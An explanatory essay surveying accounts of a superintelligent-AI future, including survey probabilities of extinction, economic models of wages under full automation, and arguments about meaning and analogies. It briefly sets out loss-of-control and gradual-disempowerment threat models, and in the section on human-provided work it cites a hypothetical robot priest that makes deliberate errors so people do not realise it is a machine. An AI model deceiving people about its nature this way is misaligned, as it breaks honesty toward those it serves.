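Control could also stay with a small number of people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this expectation the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first country or company to automate AI research will pull ahead, use its lead to develop superior weapons and disarm everyone else. Its proponents expect the winner to keep control of its AI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to lose control.

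Amadori and colleagues report the belief that once AI speeds up its own development, any lead can only grow. That does not follow from fast growth alone. Suppose two labs both double their AI's capability every six months and one is six months ahead. It will always be twice as capable, but the other will always reach the same level six months later. The leader pulls away only if more capable AI also improves at a faster percentage rate. In a simple model:

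percentage growth rate = c × (present capability)^r

Here c is a positive constant. If r is zero, the ratio between the labs stays the same. If r is above zero, the leader pulls away, and if it is below zero, the follower catches up. Copying, spying and hiring a rival's staff can also help the follower.

| Account | How fast does AI's capability grow? | How fast do institutions absorb it? | Do humans keep control? | Who gets the gains? |
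|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance (Amodei) | Very fast | Quickly in medicine, less surely elsewhere | Yes, if people choose well | Most people, if governments and companies make the effort |
| Abundance (Altman) | Very fast, but it feels gradual | Quickly, as people get used to it | Yes, if developers solve the problem first | Almost everybody, if AI is cheap |
| Slow absorption | Fast | Slowly, over decades in some fields | Yes, through many ordinary safeguards | It depends on how institutions reform |
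| Gradual disempowerment | Fast enough to replace people | Quickly enough that institutions stop needing people | No, they lose it step by step | A shrinking number of people, perhaps nobody in the end |
| Dominance | Very fast | Armed forces first | Yes, but only the winners | The winning country or company |
| Extinction | Very fast at some point | Too slowly to matter | No | Nobody |

Almost everyone in the table expects AI capabilities to grow quickly, including those who expect the effects to be slow, so the speed of AI progress is a poor guide to which account is right. Amodei and Yudkowsky could agree about what next year's models will be able to do and still expect opposite futures, because they disagree about whether people can control advanced AI.

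Slow institutions might give workers time to retrain, but they would also delay new medicines and laws against dangerous uses. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions move slowly, but he worries about it more.

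The writers say least about ownership. Amodei says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI did little for poor countries, and Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap, but neither essay explains who would own the machines and why the owners would share. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) thinks fear of malicious superintelligence has drawn attention away from such questions.

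### Does talk of superintelligence serve its makers?

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the whole discussion helps AI companies. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), he calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that company heads warn of a catastrophe and then present themselves as the people responsible enough to prevent it, which helps them raise huge sums, avoid strict regulation and keep decisions among themselves.

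He says this also distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Software tells warehouse workers which route to walk and times their breaks, and badly paid moderators look at violent images so AI can learn to filter them. O'Sullivan adds that for decades forecasters have promised human-level AI in about 5 to 20 years, which attracts investment now and delays accountability. Armstrong and Sotala's study of such predictions partly supports him.

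Other critics doubt the idea of superintelligence itself. The philosopher Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that a machine with no feelings or moral understanding should not be called "superhuman" just because it solves problems faster. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says that there is no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the danger comes from the people who control AI, according to Common Dreams.

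The philosopher Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it would be wrong to dismiss believers in superintelligence as charlatans, because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. He separates their claims about the direction of AI from their claims about its speed and scale. A reader could therefore accept that AI is heading towards superintelligence but doubt that it will transform the world within a few years.

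A claim can be true even if someone profits from it. Good described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, long before there were AI companies to promote, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the companies' product. The sceptics' motives can be questioned too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, including her, would like it to be true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the companies' warnings may be self-serving but say dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

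The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, in three survey experiments published in 2025 with 10,800 people in total. People who read about the extinction risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not cover O'Sullivan's complaint about how governments and funders spend their time and money. He says his argument does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. Someone who fears extinction can agree with him that warehouse workers need protection now.

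### What probabilities do experts give?

Scher told TVW that the median AI researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He was citing the research group AI Impacts, which in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those it invited. The survey did find a median of 10%, but for a different question.

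| What the question asked about | Who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 AI researchers | 10% |
| The same outcome as in the first question, within the next 100 years | 655 AI researchers | 5% |

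All of these questions counted a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. The answers also depend on the wording. One question asked how likely AI was to cause such an outcome in any way, and another asked only about outcomes caused by losing control of AI. The second cannot be more likely than the first, but its median answer was higher. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, and mentioning a specific danger probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

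AI Impacts asked researchers to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance.

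The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament used a narrower definition of extinction, fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute later asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss their reasons. By the end, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was about timing, because when the institute asked about very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%.

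All these people answered before this year's advances in mathematics and the attack on Hugging Face, so their views may have changed. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner and one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams. An estimate like this includes a guess about whether governments will act in time, so two people can give the same number for very different reasons, as Ann and Ben did with the cancer cure.

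## What would happen to work, income and people's time?

In most futures where people survive, machines eventually do nearly everything people now do for pay. Economists have modelled how this would affect prices and wages. Nobody has a comparable model of how people would spend their days, but studies that followed people who lost their jobs, retired or won the lottery give some clues.

### A cheaper basket

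Suppose Ann earns $3,000 a month and spends it all on a basket of things. Machines make 70% of the basket free, including her food, clothes and phone. The other 30%, mostly rent, keeps its price. The basket now costs $900, so her income buys about 3.3 baskets. If the machines later became a million times more productive, she could still buy only 3.3, because free goods can't get any cheaper.

The same sum works for other prices. If a and b are the new prices of the two parts, as fractions of the old ones, then:

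baskets = 1 / (0.7 × a + 0.3 × b)

| Price of the 70% | Price of the 30% | Baskets the same income buys |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to nothing | Stays the same | 3.3 |
| Falls by 90% | Stays the same | 2.7 |
| Falls to nothing | Doubles | 1.7 |
| Falls to nothing | Rises to 3.3 times its old level | 1.0 |

Ann would spend the $2,100 she saves on other things rather than buy 3.3 identical baskets. If she and her neighbours all use their savings to bid for better homes, rents will rise and offset part of the gain. The calculation also leaves out anything that isn't in today's basket. If a machine discovers a cure for Ann's arthritis, she gains something that no income could buy before.

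### What would stay expensive

American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Robots could build houses cheaply, but they could not make more land in the middle of a popular city. The economists Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012 and found that rising land prices explained about 80% of the increase since the Second World War. Land might matter less if nobody had to live near a job, though people would still compete for sea views and good neighbours.

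Positional goods would stay scarce too, because a theatre has only one front row however rich the audience becomes. Fortune (2026) reports that in an experiment by the economists Alex Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that a random group of others could not buy it.

The price of a service that people want from a human is harder to guess, because it depends on what else the human could earn. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did when it was written. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they will leave, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. If machines pushed down pay in most other jobs, the effect would reverse, and human company might become cheap and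 the people who provide it badly paid.

### Two models of wages

Two well-known models of full automation reach conclusions that sound opposite. Wages collapse in one, but in the other workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as tiny tasks that range from simple to complex. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that threshold rises each year as computing power grows. The tasks depend on one another, as chopping and tasting do in cooking, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce.

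Automating a task affects pay in two ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. The gain in productivity is larger at the start, so wages rise, but the crowding eventually wins. Workers stop being scarce once machines can do this share of all tasks:

share of tasks = K / (K + L)

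Here K is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, and L is the amount of labour. On tasks that machines can do, a unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the share is 10/11, or 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example with these numbers, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Output ends up eleven times its starting level.

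They also simulated four paths over time:

| Scenario | Which tasks machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain | Rise along with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
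| Bout of automation | Many quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

When wages collapse, they fall to what a machine doing the same work would earn, not to zero. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, a worker's pay falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds, while the economy grows by 18% a year.

The outcome for workers depends mainly on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh think they may, because a brain has finite computing power. Scarcity of things nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, hurts workers. If a tenth of all income goes to the owners of such resources, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Automated research helps workers because it can make all work, including theirs, more productive and so raise wages again after a collapse.

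In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that enough computing power can replicate any kind of human work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if growth would stall without it, such as producing food and energy or advancing science. He calls other work supplementary, including hospitality, the arts and judging court cases. In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but people may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

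Once that happens, a worker is worth the compute that he or she saves:

wage = output from one unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

For supplementary work that nobody has automated, the wage stays below the cost of having a machine do it, because otherwise employers would use the machine. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy. Labour's share of income can't exceed the human share of all computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the top of that range, eight billion people supply 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second. If machines supplied 10³⁰, about a billion times what he says they can supply now, labour would receive at most 0.8% of income.

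Yet total wages never fall below their level before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AI and producing things as people used to. They would earn their old wages there. In an efficient economy, moving them can't increase total output, so they must already be earning at least that much outside. He admits the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, though he expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy.

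The two models conflict less than they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's simplest version, the wage when machines do everything equals the wage when machines do nothing. Pay is higher in between, when machines do much of the work but people are still needed, which is the situation of today's workers. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computers. In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that workers could still lose as the economy moves from today's partial automation to full automation.

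Automation could also be slow. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, such as checking products for faults. It estimated that in many cases employing people would stay cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually from one task to another. If automation depends on sudden improvements in AI, some workers would suddenly lose much of their pay, while others would earn large premiums until their own work was automated.

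### Who owns the machines

If nearly all income goes to the owners of machines, a household's living standard depends on what it owns and what the government gives it. Suppose output per person is 100 and wages make up 60 of it. If output then rises to 1,000 and labour's share falls to 5%, wages fall to 50, so a person who lives on wages is poorer even though the economy is ten times as rich. A tax of 10% on the other 950, shared equally, would add 95 and bring that person's income to 145.

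Ownership is far more unequal than earning power, since each person has only one brain to earn with but can own any amount of property. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

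They expect compute and robots to become the bottleneck, and the income from them to approach 100% of all income. A tax on wages would then raise very little. They favour either giving everyone a stake in the machines (universal basic capital) or paying everyone an income from taxes on capital. They want that income to rise with capital income, because a fixed sum would fall further and further behind.

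Countries that own no AI companies would find this harder. Growiec and colleagues point out that people in such a country would have no more access to profits that go to foreigners than to profits that an independent AI keeps for itself. Trammell and Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that poor countries have usually caught up by combining foreign machines with their own cheap labour, and that this approach would no longer help them. They conclude that unless the rich become unusually generous, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme.

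Governments have never agreed on such a tax, and capital moves easily to countries that don't charge it. Voters might also lose the power to insist on one, through the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A basic income could pay for everyone's food, but not everyone could live in the most desirable places.

### Work that people want from people

The blogger Richard Hanania thinks there will always be work, even if machines do everything better and more cheaply. This is compatible with both models. In Restrepo's model, people still have jobs because using a computer for their work would take it away from other work. The models' gloomy predictions are about pay, which could fall a long way without anyone becoming unemployed.

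A stronger reply is that some work is valuable because a person does it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects workers to move into the relational sector, much as 40% of the American workforce once left farms for factories and offices. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this sector covers anything whose value depends partly on human involvement. In his experiments with Graelin Mandel, exclusivity added much less to what people would pay for a product if AI had helped to make it, apparently because they assumed that AI could easily make more. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Philip Trammell gives the example of a concert, where employing human performers is part of putting on the event even if robots could play just as well.

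This could keep wages high if people continue to spend a steady share of their income on such things. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) contains a proof for a similar case, in which an essential physical job remains that no machine can do:

labour's share of income = the share of spending that goes to that kind of work

If 30% of spending goes to human services, workers get 30% of output however large the economy grows. If that share keeps shrinking as people get richer, wages fall behind again. The experiments don't show which will happen, because they measured what people would pay for single products in today's economy.

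Restrepo doubts that people will insist on a human when the stakes are high. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of sport, where spectators pay to see human athletes struggle. Both seem right about their own example, so demand for human workers would depend largely on whether most jobs are more like medicine or sport.

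*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives another reason for companies to keep employing people. It argues that they will be able to run AI agents much faster than anyone can check the agents' work, so human checking will be the bottleneck. That would make human judgement valuable, at least until people trust machines to check other machines.

Even a large relational sector might not benefit the people who now work in it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes work valued for a person's presence, for its human origin and for having someone responsible if something goes wrong. A therapist offers both presence and responsibility. But women, migrants and people on low incomes do most care work, and they may not receive the extra money that customers pay for a human. Customers also need to know that they are dealing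 with a human. Korinek and Suh imagine a robot priest who makes occasional mistakes on purpose so that nobody notices it is a robot.

A government could reserve jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. In their 20-year scenario, a planner who wants the fastest wage growth starts to hold back automation after year 14. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

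### Late 2026

None of this is visible yet in the American jobs figures. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary month. The count leaves out people whom companies chose not to hire because of AI, and it includes any layoffs that companies wrongly blamed on AI. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above the usual trend.

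In November, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% counting the stock market boom that came with it. Most of this gain comes from spending on AI, and Furman calls the signs that AI is making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow absorption, but they don't rule out a later collapse in wages, because Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario also begins with normal growth and slightly rising pay. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that policy should be able to change quickly because such scenarios differ so widely.

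In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) says he expects no mass unemployment. He thinks many people will collect data for AI systems or take part in human experiments that regulators will still want. He also expects people to work harder for years, because anyone who learns to use AI early, even a dog trainer, will have an advantage. More free time would come later, a forecast similar to Keynes's 15-hour week, but Cowen, who is 64, doubts he will live to see it unless AI greatly extends his life.

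### Nothing left that needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that AI does what people want, that nobody starts a war and that everyone shares the wealth. He then asks what people would have reason to do.

Bostrom starts by supposing that machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with hobbies and family. He points out that people do much of their leisure for a result too. Ann jogs to keep fit, but a pill might make her just as fit. She spends an afternoon looking for a birthday present, but a system that knows her friend's tastes would choose a better one. Ben studies Spanish, but advanced enough technology might put the language straight into his brain. He reads to his daughter partly so that she learns, and a robot might teach her better.

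If people do something only to get a result, a machine could provide that result without their effort. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and the wider loss of the need for human effort "deep redundancy". Enjoying the effort would not restore the need for it, because a drug or a brain implant might produce the same feeling. People would have a reason to do something themselves only if they valued doing it for its own sake.

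Bostrom thinks much of what makes life worthwhile would survive. People could still feel pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things that are worth doing for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that drops it in doesn't help. The philosopher Bernard Suits similarly defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Other people can give us purposes too. If Ann's grandmother wants Ann to visit, a robot can't make the visit for Ann.

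He concludes that such a life could be much better than ours, although some kinds of purpose would be hard to keep. The argument about jobs requires only machines that work as well as people, while the one about jogging and Spanish requires far more advanced medicine and brain technology. Until those exist, people would still have practical reasons to exercise and study. The parenting example is the weakest, because many parents read to a child mainly to be with her, and the child may want her father rather than a better reader.

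### People who already live without work

Unemployment is usually bad for people. When the textile factory at Marienthal, an Austrian village, closed around 1930, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the families who had depended on it. Villagers had far more time to read, and the library dropped its fee, but borrowing fell by about half. In 2009 the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of employed people. Some of the difference is because people with psychological problems lose their jobs more often, but the studies that followed people over time found that losing a job also harms them.

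When people work less, they often spend much of the extra time passively. Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis found that Americans spent about half of the working hours they lost in the recession after 2007 on leisure, mostly sleep and television, and another 30 to 40% on unpaid work at home.

Retirement also takes away work, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% just after they turn 62, the age at which they can first claim a state pension and when many stop working. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared people in their early sixties across the US, England and 11 other European countries and found that early retirement damaged memory. But Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov used pension rules to separate the effect of retiring from the reasons people retire, and found that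 retiring improved Americans' health and life satisfaction.

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed people in Germany who were out of work when they reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, but their satisfaction with life rose as soon as they could call themselves retired. People who retired from a job showed no such rise. Much of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what others expect, and people would not fail in that way if nobody had a job.

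Researchers have also studied people who receive money without working for it. David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so most kept working. In a survey 5 to 22 years after the win, people with large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than people with small ones. In an American experiment that began in 2020, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and spent most of the extra time on leisure.

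So money that arrives without work doesn't usually ruin people. But $1,000 a month is not enough to live on, and three years is a short time. The lottery winners lived among neighbours who still had jobs, and most retired people have decades of work behind them. Nobody has studied a generation that grew up expecting never to work.

### Would anybody have something to look forward to?

In autumn 2026 several writers argued about whether a successful AI future would be worth living in. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, a reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Hanania, who wrote that the essay annoyed him, quotes her describing a world where output rises a hundredfold or more and yet there is "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". She thinks people could build something better. Ann's budget shows how Piper's description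 could be right, because output could rise a hundredfold in things that Ann already has enough of.

Borretti (2026), in *We Won’t “Just Hang Out”*, is gloomier about friendship. Borretti, a programmer, doubts that people will meet others and that both sides will want to spend time together, as those who expect an endless holiday assume. People meet at work, at university or through shared projects, and he expects these to disappear. As a teenager he made friends in chatrooms where he had gone for help installing the Linux operating system, but today he would ask Claude. He expects AI entertainment to be more tempting than company, and fears that people who have never struggled with anything will be dull to talk to. Existing friendships might last, but they would be a "non-renewable resource".

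Some evidence supports him. Americans spent about an hour a day with friends in 2003 and about 20 minutes in 2020, according to the US Surgeon General, although the pandemic caused part of the fall. Working hours hardly fell before the pandemic, so people can lose touch with their friends even while they keep their jobs. His own example partly counts against him, though, because nobody paid him to install Linux. He made friends because he and other people cared about the same difficult thing and needed help with it. People could still meet that way if they chose to take up difficult things and agreed not to ask a machine for help.

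In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) expects that after a "eucatastrophe", a sudden turn that prevents disaster, people would find different things meaningful, and he sees no reason for meaning itself to run out. He argues that only a minority find their work meaningful, and that many others enjoy the companionship at work but not the work itself. They could keep the companionship without the tedium, perhaps in something like a much better version of village life.

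Chapman may underestimate how many people think their work matters. Robert Dur and Max van Lent analysed surveys of about 100,000 workers in 47 countries and found that only 8% considered their job socially useless, while another 17% had doubts. A useful job can still be tedious, so these figures don't refute him, but they suggest that without their jobs most people would lose the feeling that others need what they do. Restrepo ends his economics paper on the same worry. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his model of the future "we would not be missed".

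Cowen thinks the problem over the next few decades will be too much meaning, because people will have to rebuild companies, universities and governments around AI. He expects the effort to exhaust them, though he allows that a quiet life of playing the flute and petting sheep may come in some very distant future.

### Chess after the computers

For almost thirty years, chess players have lived with machines that beat them. The best programs are now rated at least 700 Elo points above the best human players, who could expect to score only a point or two in 100 games against them.

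People still play chess, even though programs now play at a level no person can reach. Chess.com, the largest website for playing chess, had 100 million registered members by the end of 2022 and more than 200 million in 2025, though many of those accounts are inactive. The pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy caused much of the growth. Programs play championships against each other online, but far more people watch Magnus Carlsen. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves by professional players of Go, another board game, and found that people's decisions became better and more original after a machine first beat a top professional in 2016.

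This supports Bostrom's claim about artificial purposes and Imas's claim that people value what a human does. The value of a win depends on everyone believing that a person earned it, and protecting that belief takes effort. Any player can now use a phone to find the best move, so tournaments search players for hidden devices, and websites analyse their games for signs of cheating.

Some players did lose something. Lee Sedol, a Go champion who had devoted his life to being the best, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later and said that even if he became the best player he would still face "an entity that cannot be defeated". Most chess players never hoped to be the best and never earned a living from the game, so they lost little when machines surpassed them. A truck driver or nurse who loses a job to a machine also loses an income, and may not want to keep doing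 the work as a hobby.

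## When does an analogy help?

People use chess as an analogy for life under superintelligence because chess players have lived with machines that beat them. Reasoning by analogy means inferring that what held in a familiar case will hold in a new one because the two share a structure. But any two things are alike in some way. *Analogy Expertise and Experience*, an article on legal reasoning, gives the example of a green hat and a green truck, which share a colour and not much else. Anyone reasoning by analogy therefore needs a way to tell which similarities matter.

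### What carries over

The best-known answer from psychology comes from Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*. Comparing a battery to a reservoir works because both store energy and release it to power something else, even though one is small and full of chemicals and the other is huge and full of water.

Gentner proposed that people match up the parts of the two cases and then follow three rules. They drop the features of single objects, such as the sun being yellow. They try to keep the relations between objects, such as a planet going round the sun. And they prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially one of cause and effect. Her main example is the old picture of the atom as a small solar system:

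Solar system: the sun attracts the planet → the planet goes round the sun

Atom: the nucleus attracts the electron → the electron goes round the nucleus

The sun is both heavier and hotter than its planets. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they apply "heavier" to the nucleus because mass helps determine which body orbits the other, but they don't apply "hotter".

Even a neat analogy, such as the one between an atom and the solar system, can be wrong. According to the physics of the time, an electron circling a nucleus should have given off energy and fallen in within a tiny fraction of a second. Atoms last, so electrons can't move the way planets do. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls the claims that people carry over "candidate inferences". They must fit the structure the two cases share and not contradict known facts about the new case, and they should be relevant to what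 the person wants to know. A good analogy can therefore suggest what to look for, but people need evidence about the new case to confirm it.

People are also poor at finding useful analogies. In one experiment Gentner describes, participants had to argue about a situation with the same underlying structure as a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also looked like the film, 70% used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it didn't. Experts do better within their own field. People thinking about superintelligence will probably think first of things that look like it, such as film robots, even if a change in who owned farmland would be a better guide.

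### Six common analogies

| Analogy | What may carry over | Where it breaks | Part of daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and other animals | The abler species takes what it wants, so the others' fate depends on its goals | Animals did not build us | Safety, a say in decisions |
| The Industrial Revolution | Machines take over tasks, output rises and workers move to other tasks | There may be no other tasks to move to | Work and income, prices |
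| Electricity | A cheap input with many uses brings big gains only after people reorganise | AI might do the reorganising | Work, chores |
| Nuclear weapons | Rivals build something dangerous because each fears the other will | People can copy software, and everyone has a use for it | Safety |
| A more advanced civilisation | The newcomers know far more than we do | People could never catch up with a better kind of mind | Health, safety, a say in decisions |
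| Inherited wealth | Money comes without work | Heirs live among people who still work | Time use, relationships |

People who fear superintelligence often mention gorillas, whose survival now depends more on us than on them. This argument is about power over land and food, so it doesn't need the ladder picture of intelligence. It also doesn't show that the weaker species must die out. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon, about a thousand mountain gorillas survive in protected parks, and farmers keep more than 20 billion chickens. These animals' fates depended on what people wanted from them. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence's goals would matter enormously, but it isn't evidence of what those goals would be. The people who train a superintelligence would have some influence over its goals, which gorillas never had over ours.

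The Industrial Revolution eventually made workers much richer, but slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only about 12%. Wages caught up later, partly because there was plenty of work that machines could not do. Under full automation there might be no such work, and human labor could lose its value as the labor of horses did. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, because engines could pull things more cheaply and there was little other work for the animals. Unlike horses, people can own the machines and vote on how to tax them.

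People who compare AI with nuclear weapons are usually thinking of the arms race, and that part of the analogy fits well. It fits less well for control. Making a bomb takes uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first one was built. Training a large model also takes big, visible data centres, but once somebody publishes the finished model, anyone can copy the file. Ordinary households would also want AI that could give them good medical care, while they have no use for a warhead. Making Science Public (2024) quotes an objection that nuclear-style regulation wouldn't stop people from building powerful AI but would protect technology companies from competition.

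An essay in Nautilus compares superintelligence to an alien species that lands with the answers to all our scientific questions. The essay is hopeful because people would have to learn to communicate with the aliens and then spend perhaps generations learning what they know. It also notes that people still run marathons, though a fast car covers the distance in about a tenth of the time, and still make mechanical watches, though quartz watches keep better time. The watch example is less encouraging for workers, since employment in the Swiss watch industry fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to little more than 30,000 by the mid-1980s, even though the craft survived.

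Meetings between human societies give mixed evidence about what meeting a superintelligence would be like. Contact with Europeans was a catastrophe for the peoples of the Americas, largely because of diseases that a machine would not carry. American warships forced their way into Japan in 1853, and within about fifty years Japan had industrialised and beaten Russia in a war. But the Japanese were as intelligent as the Americans and lacked only their technology. If a superintelligence thinks better than people do, they could not catch up by studying unless they also changed their brains.

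Inherited wealth is the only one of the six analogies that is mainly about how people would spend their days. Keynes used it in his 1930 essay, where he called the rich of his time an "advance guard" for everyone else and found their example "very depressing". There is some evidence that inheritances reduce work. In 1993 the economists Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen found that single Americans who inherited more than about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to stop working as those who inherited less than $25,000. But heirs can buy other people's time, and their money puts them ahead of their neighbours. If everyone lived on payments from machines, nobody would get ahead that way, and a government might be able to stop the payments.

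### Korea, Munich and Vietnam

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson sent large numbers of American troops to Vietnam. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified papers to study how Johnson's advisers reasoned. Much of their reasoning relied on three analogies. Officials who favoured the war relied mostly on the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler and got a larger war, and on Korea, where American troops had pushed back a Communist invasion from the north. George Ball, who opposed the war, warned that America would end up like France, which Vietnamese forces had defeated at Dien Bien Phu in 1954.

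Khong argued that leaders use analogies to think as well as to persuade. Analogies helped Johnson's officials decide what kind of problem they had, how much was at stake and which response might work. Korea also gave them a reason to limit the war, since China had joined the fighting there when American troops came near its border. This helps explain why Johnson increased the bombing gradually and did not invade the north.

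In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich". Because the note was private, it is better evidence of his thinking than a speech would be. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but did not convince him.

American officials compared Vietnam to Korea because both were Asian countries with a Communist north and a non-Communist south, but they missed a difference in what caused the wars. *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (American Diplomacy, 2011) argues that major Communist powers directed the war in Korea, while the conflict in Vietnam had local roots. American troops could push an invading army back over a border, but many of their opponents in Vietnam already lived in the south.

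Khong's book is strong evidence that analogies can influence very important decisions. It doesn't show how often they mislead, because he studied decisions that turned out badly and people remember bad analogies better than useful ones.

### Making experts write their analogies down

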